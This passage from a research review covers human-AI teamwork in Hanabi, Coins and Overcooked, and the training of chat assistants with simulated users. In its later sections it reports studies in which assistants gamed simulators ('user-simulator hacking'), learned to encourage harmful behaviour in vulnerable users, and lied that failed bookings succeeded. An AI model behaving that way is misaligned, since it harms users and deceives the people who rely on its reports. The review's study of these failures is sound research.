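The 19 people who considered themselves experienced rated Other-Play far lower than the ten novices did. The gap was more than one standard deviation on four of the five statements compared, and 0.75 on the fifth. The two groups rated SmartBot about the same. One person complained about Other-Play, "I gave him information and he just throws it away." Mental workload was the only comparison without a clear winner. Comments suggest that Other-Play sometimes took little effort because people had given up on working with it, so a low workload rating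 can be a bad sign.

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study in which 241 people played four games with each of two agents, drawn from a set of eight. This time people rated SmartBot and Other-Play about equally as teammates. The researchers say this largely supports the earlier result, but people in the earlier study clearly preferred SmartBot. People gave some of their highest ratings to agents trained by Off-Belief Learning, so they don't simply dislike learned partners.

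The link between score and opinion was again weak. With a random-playing agent excluded, the correlation between a team's score and the person's rating of the teamwork was 0.20, so score accounts for about 4% of the variation in ratings. An agent's average score with agents from other methods didn't predict the ratings (r = 0.05, p = .344). Other-Play and a related method, Any-Play, were the best of the eight at playing with other agents, but people rated both poorly.

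People could also press a button whenever a move looked questionable. In 43% of the presses that followed the agent playing a card, the agent should have known the card was unplayable. Agents rarely make such moves, but people seem to remember them. Siu and colleagues estimate that when the share of moves that discard a card known to be playable is one percentage point higher, the teamwork rating is nine points lower, about a quarter of the scale. This estimate should be treated with caution because it uses data from only seven agents, and the discards were measured in games between agents.

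They also doubt that all their findings would carry over to other tasks. In Hanabi, people gave higher ratings to agents with more varied actions, but on a production line they might want a partner who does the same thing every time. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) develops questionnaires meant for a wider range of work, using data from 409 people in three studies of teamwork with AI and other automation. In one study, 94 people played Hanabi with another person, with a rule-based program called Piers, and with a network that had learned by playing with Piers. This design is useful for fixed-partner training because people judge the learner, its training partner and a human teammate by the same standard.

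### Would people choose the partner again?

In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) asked what people's preferences depend on, if not the score. They used Coins, a game with separate rewards in which a player earns one point for taking any coin, but the other player loses two points if the coin is their colour. They trained a selfish agent and a prosocial one, which was trained to increase its partner's reward as well as its own. They made a clumsy version of each by replacing half its actions with random ones.

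In the first study, 101 people played with all four agents, rated how warm and competent each seemed, and compared them in pairs. These impressions predicted their preferences better than their scores did. Each extra point of perceived warmth multiplied the odds of preferring an agent by 2.23. Each extra point of perceived competence slightly lowered the odds, multiplying them by 0.78, perhaps because a competent selfish agent takes more of people's coins. A second study with 99 people and no negative payoffs had similar results.

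Unsurprisingly, one opinion predicts another, so the third study gave people a real choice. Each of 301 people played a paid game with an agent, rated the agent, and then chose whether to play the next game with it or alone. Each extra point of rated warmth multiplied the odds of choosing the agent by 2.10, which would raise a 50% chance to 68%. Rated competence made no detectable difference (p = .88). Impressions accounted for 24% of the variation in choices, and score accounted for 10%.

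Warmth matters in Coins because a cold agent gains at your expense. In a common-payoff game an agent can't gain that way, and it may seem cold because it doesn't get out of your way. The results of Cross-Environment Cooperation suggest this, since people liked those agents best and collided with them least.

### What a test of accommodation should record

Suppose a person plays one game with each of two agents and meets each of them 20 times at a doorway:

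| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Soups delivered | 8 | 8 |
| Meetings at which the person gave way | 17 | 6 |
| Timesteps the person spent waiting | 60 | 25 |
| Timesteps the agent spent waiting | 10 | 40 |

A leaderboard would rank the agents equally, but the first agent left most of the adjusting to the person. Overcooked already records every move, so reporting who changed course and who waited would take researchers almost no extra work.

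The counts need a baseline, because some people give way to everyone. Researchers could first record how each person moves around the kitchen alone and with another person, then measure how far the agent pushes them from those habits. They should also check that the agent adjusts to the person and doesn't just happen to share their habits. For example, they could start two games from the same position, one with a scripted cook who goes clockwise and one with a scripted cook who goes counterclockwise. An agent that takes the same route in both games has accommodated at most one of the cooks.

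Evaluations should report results for the least skilled participants separately. They need to measure skill beforehand, because a low score with the agent could mean either that the player is weak or that the agent failed to accommodate them. Dividing each person's score with the agent by their score with a good human partner would serve the same purpose as best-response proximity. Experts' results should also be reported separately, because in the 2021 Hanabi study the novices' ratings were a poor guide to how much the experts disliked Other-Play.

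Finally, people should be able to choose whether to play with the agent again, preferably after several games, once they know what it demands of them. This choice can mislead unless researchers also check how the pair divided the work. Some of McKee and colleagues' participants felt guilty about the prosocial agents, and one admitted, "I stole some of their coins because it was easy." In a shared kitchen, people might likewise choose an agent that fetches every onion while they stand by the hatch.

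## What happens when the fixed partner is a simulated user?

Training a chatbot over whole conversations requires someone to play the user. People are too slow and expensive for the number of practice conversations needed, so a second language model usually writes the user's messages. This *user simulator* has a goal, such as writing a blog post about learning a language, and the assistant has to work out the details by talking to it.

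A simulator that nobody retrains is a frozen partner that reacts. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, describe the user as the environment's transition function. If h is the conversation so far, a is the assistant's reply and g is the user's goal, the conversation continues with message u with probability

U(u | h, a, g)

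where U is the simulator. The conversation itself serves as the partner's memory. The assistant can't see g, so it has to infer what the user wants, much as an ad hoc teammate infers a type.

A conversation has no built-in score like the count of delivered soups in Overcooked. The designer has to add a judge, usually another language model, or ask the simulator for a rating. The agent can then learn to exploit errors in the judge as well as in the partner.

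### CollabLLM

Chatbot training has mostly rewarded each reply on its own, which favours answering at once even if the request is vague. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead reward a reply for the conversation it leads to. Their method has four steps:

1. The assistant, a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, reads the conversation so far and writes a reply.
2. GPT-4o-mini, told to role-play a user with a particular goal, continues the conversation with the assistant for a limited number of turns. The program samples several such continuations.
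3. The program scores each continued conversation, and the average is the reply's reward.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. One of the algorithms they used, direct preference optimization, compares a better and a worse reply to the same conversation and shifts probability towards the better one.

In symbols, the reward for reply a is

E[ R(h, a, future turns) ], where R = task success − min(λ · length, 1) + judge's rating

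The length term penalises conversations that take a lot of reading and writing, and the judge rates qualities such as how engaging the assistant is.

In one example, the user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained model writes one that also changes everything to lower case and removes common words, which the user didn't want. The trained model first asks about details such as which splitting tool to use. A judge that sees only the first reply rates the complete-looking answer higher, but the question is rated higher when the rest of the conversation is simulated, because it leads to working code.

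The gains in simulation were modest in absolute terms. The model trained by preference optimization during live simulation solved 16.5% of the maths problems, compared with 12.5% for the same base model prompted to ask questions, and 13% of the coding problems, compared with 11%. In document writing, it scored 92 out of 100 for interactivity and the prompted model scored 62, but the training reward included a similar rating.

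The training also made the assistant ask more questions in general. On a separate test, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but it did so on 28% of clear ones, up from 10%.

Training with a frozen simulated user can still help real people. Wu and colleagues had 201 people each write a document with one of three assistants over at least eight turns. Compared with the untrained model, the trained one raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. One person complained that the untrained assistant "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". The trained one sometimes asked for information people had already given. The study didn't compare simulators, so the benefit may come mainly from looking several turns ahead.

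### Changing only the simulator

To isolate the simulator's effect, Suh and colleagues trained several copies of one small assistant with the same judges and algorithm, and varied only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model told to role-play a user. Another was a behaviour clone, the same model trained further on messages that real people had sent to chatbots.

Following Wu and colleagues' protocol, 283 people worked on a piece of writing for at least five turns. At each turn they saw replies from two assistants and chose one. The assistant trained with the role-player won 50.6% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant, which is no better than chance. The assistant trained with the clone won 58.1% against the untrained one and 57.3% against the one trained with the role-player.

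The two studies differ in too many ways to conclude that this result contradicts *CollabLLM*, which also used a role-player, though it appears to. They used different base models and rewards, and one asked people to rate a single assistant while the other asked them to choose between two. Of the assistants trained with role-players, Suh and colleagues' participants also tried only the one trained with the simplest. On WildBench, a benchmark built from real users' requests, starting the role-player from real opening messages and giving it varied personalities both improved the assistant, though the clone still produced the best one. The benchmark's requests come from the same collection as the clone's training data, which may favour the clone a little, but the study with people avoids that problem.

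Suh and colleagues also ran a version of cross-play by pairing each assistant with simulators it hadn't trained with. The judges' average scores, out of 100, were:

| Simulator in the test | Assistant trained with the role-player | Assistant trained with the clone |
|---|---|---|
| Role-player | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Clone | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Second clone, from a different period | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The two assistants would have scored the same if tested only with the role-player. The difference appears only with users who write the way people do. Suh and colleagues also compared the clone-trained assistant to one trained with a better role-player, and the clone-trained assistant's lead grew as conversations got longer.

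A bigger model made a better clone but not a significantly better role-player. Suh and colleagues suspect that a stronger role-player writes more fluently without being more like a person. The clone helped most with open-ended work such as creative writing and made no significant difference in maths or coding, where a good result depends more on solving the problem than on understanding the user.

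*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, October 2026) trained clones that also write down a private rating of the assistant before each message. Using that rating as the reward removes the need for a separate judge and cuts the computation by more than half. The clones learned from another model's guesses at what users had thought, but on conversations that real people had rated, their ratings correlated with the people's at 0.38 to 0.40, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for role-players of the same sizes. The clones had less of an advantage as practice partners. Training with any of the simulators raised a small assistant's WildBench score from 29% to about 40% or 41%. No people tried the trained assistants.

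### How simulated customers differ from people

The most direct comparison of simulated users with real people uses τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which an agent changes orders or flight bookings while following company policy. A language model normally plays the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) had 451 people play the customer instead, on the same 165 tasks and with the same agent, and compared them with 31 simulators.

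The simulators were generally easier customers than people. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% for people, and only 1% of its turns were short, compared with 29% for people. Simulators tended to give their name, email address and order number all at once, where a person might just ask for help with a return. When something went wrong, people complained, while simulators more often tried another approach. The agent succeeded with 63.6% of people and with up to 77.8% of simulated customers, depending on the simulator.

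The human participants were also playing a role, so they may have been more patient than customers with their own money at stake. The gap between simulated users and real customers may therefore be wider than measured.

Simulators also rated the agent too generously. GPT-5.1 rated its human-likeness far higher than people did. The benchmark's automatic check was too strict, and people considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures. An agent trained on either the ratings or the check would learn something other than what customers want.

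Four models that other researchers had fine-tuned to imitate users or people did not close the gap. Agents succeeded less often with them than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' trouble following the detailed instructions for each task. We therefore can't assume that every clone will work, but this doesn't undermine Suh and colleagues' result. A partner can be unrealistic and still be useful to train with, as the randomly behaving Alice was in the button game.

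In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested 18 of the benchmark's retail tasks and found that simulated customers made the agent's success rate look too low on some tasks and too high on others. On tasks where the agent had failed all five trials with a simulated customer, it succeeded with 30.8% of participants in the United States. On tasks where it had succeeded in three of five trials, it succeeded with only 39%. The first gap is partly due to how the tasks were chosen, because an agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail five times in a row about a third of the time. This selection effect can't easily explain the second gap, although there were only three tasks at each level of simulated success.

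Changing the model behind the simulated customer moved the agent's success rate on the full set of retail tasks from 67% to 76%. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of those who spoke African American Vernacular English, a difference that a designer who tested only with simulators would miss. The simulator was a worse stand-in for the speakers of African American Vernacular English, because its results were further from theirs.

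So success with a simulator is a poor guide to how often an agent will succeed with people, though it may be a better guide to which assistant they prefer. *SimulatorArena* (2025), a benchmark built on 909 conversations about maths tutoring and document writing, reports a rank correlation of 0.7 with human judgements for simulators given a profile of the user's background and writing style. A developer choosing between agents would need people to compare a range of them, which neither τ-bench study had people do.

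### Learning what the simulator likes

An assistant can learn to exploit a predictable simulator. In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained customer-service agents with one simulator at two settings of randomness. The agent with the nearly deterministic customer earned more reward in training. When a different model played the customer, that agent's score on retail tasks peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply, although its score with the original simulator stayed high. The agent trained with the more random customer maintained its performance and eventually overtook the other agent.

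Zeng and colleagues call this user-simulator hacking, and suggest that the agent had learned phrasings that drew extra hints from the simulator. They don't identify any such phrasings, so the agent may instead have become too used to one customer's style. In either case, the agent performed worse with unfamiliar users after more training.

The danger is greater when the reward is the user's approval. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama 3 8B on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. When the chatbot acted as a therapist for users with problems such as substance abuse, it learned to encourage harmful behaviour. When users asked for bookings that always failed because of a technical error they couldn't see, it learned to tell them the bookings had succeeded.

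At first, every simulated user rewarded such replies. The researchers then cut the share of users who did so to 2% in the therapy setting. A background description implied that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other 98% were independent and disapproved of harmful advice. The chatbot still learned to encourage the 2% and behaved properly with everyone else.

A small share is enough because the chatbot doesn't have to compromise. If a share ρ of users reward bad advice, its average reward is

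ρ · (reward from those users) + (1 − ρ) · (reward from the rest)

If the chatbot can tell the groups apart, it can maximise each term separately. A smaller ρ means the chatbot has fewer chances to discover the behaviour during training, but it doesn't reduce the reward for the behaviour. Unlike the learner that tested for tolerant partners in the prisoner's dilemma, the chatbot doesn't have to give up any reward to find out who it is talking to.

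Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in ordinary safety data, up to three quarters of the total, barely reduced the harm but improved scores on standard safety tests. They also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying and began to talk people out of booking, which is harder to detect.

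The experiment used only simulated users, and the researchers built the weakness into them. It is strong evidence about what happens when a chatbot is trained with such users, but it doesn't estimate how many real people would reward a chatbot for bad advice.

Later work found smaller and less uniform effects. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social-media posts that a simulated audience preferred. Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. Disinformation rose from 1.7% to as much as 4.8% in one model's posts but fell from 7.8% to as little as 5.5% in the other's.

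Improvements learned from simulators can carry over to real people, who also preferred one trained model's sales pitches to the untrained model's in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. Training also raised misrepresentation in the pitches, but only from 2.3% to 2.6%, so most of the preference must have come from something other than deception.

### Two models and one maze

A simulated user is a language model, and two language models don't necessarily cooperate well. *The Collaboration Gap* tested 32 models on small mazes. Two agents each got a map with about half the squares hidden, and they had to agree on every move in conversation. For comparison, each model also solved mazes alone, with either the full map or both partial maps.

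Most models that could solve the mazes alone did much worse when paired with a copy of themselves. Splitting the information between two maps explains only part of this, because the solo test also included that difficulty. The agents often failed to establish what their words meant. In one conversation, one agent gave coordinates as row and column while its copy read them as column and row. The start and the goal were on the diagonal, where both readings give the same cell, so nothing looked wrong at first.

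This is almost the reverse of self-play in games. The maze agents had not trained with copies of themselves, and identical weights didn't give them a shared way of describing a grid.

OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 on average when o3 opened the conversation and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did, on a scale where 1 means reaching the goal. When the weaker model opened, o3 tended to copy its vaguer style. A single opening message from o3 substantially improved the play of two weaker agents, because it set out the coordinates and asked for the missing squares. Bringing o3 in later helped less.

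In most conversations with a chatbot, the person speaks first, often vaguely. A simulated user that opens with a complete and orderly request makes the assistant's task easier, as o3 did for the weaker models, so the assistant misses some of the practice it needs.

The models in this test date from 2025 or earlier. Stronger models have since written game-playing programs that cooperate well with programs from other runs. Current models may therefore not show the same drop in the maze, although writing these programs is a different task.

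### From kitchens to conversations

The mathematics of a frozen partner applies unchanged to conversations. Suh and colleagues' experiment also directly supports two findings from the games. Testing an agent with its training partner can hide failures with other partners, and a model of real behaviour can be better to practise with than an artificial partner. The evidence for training with a varied pool of partners is weaker. Adding personalities and adding randomness both helped, but these studies didn't test whether partners built to need different responses would help an assistant as they help a cook in the games.

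Accommodation is harder to observe in a conversation than in a kitchen, where one can count how often each partner steps aside. A person accommodates a chatbot by rewording a question, supplying details it should have asked for or giving up on part of the request, and a preference between two replies records none of this. Zhou and colleagues come closer to measuring it with a survey of how much effort it took people to answer the agent's questions.

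The concern about people adapting to the agent rests mostly on analogy. In Overcooked, players learned the fixed routes of self-play agents, and users may likewise learn which phrasings a chatbot needs. The simulators here start each conversation from scratch, and the studies with people didn't follow anyone over weeks of use.

A clone of users also goes out of date. Suh and colleagues' main clone was trained on people's conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024, and people may write differently to an assistant that asks good questions. Suh and colleagues, like Carroll and colleagues, suggest retraining the simulator as the assistant changes.
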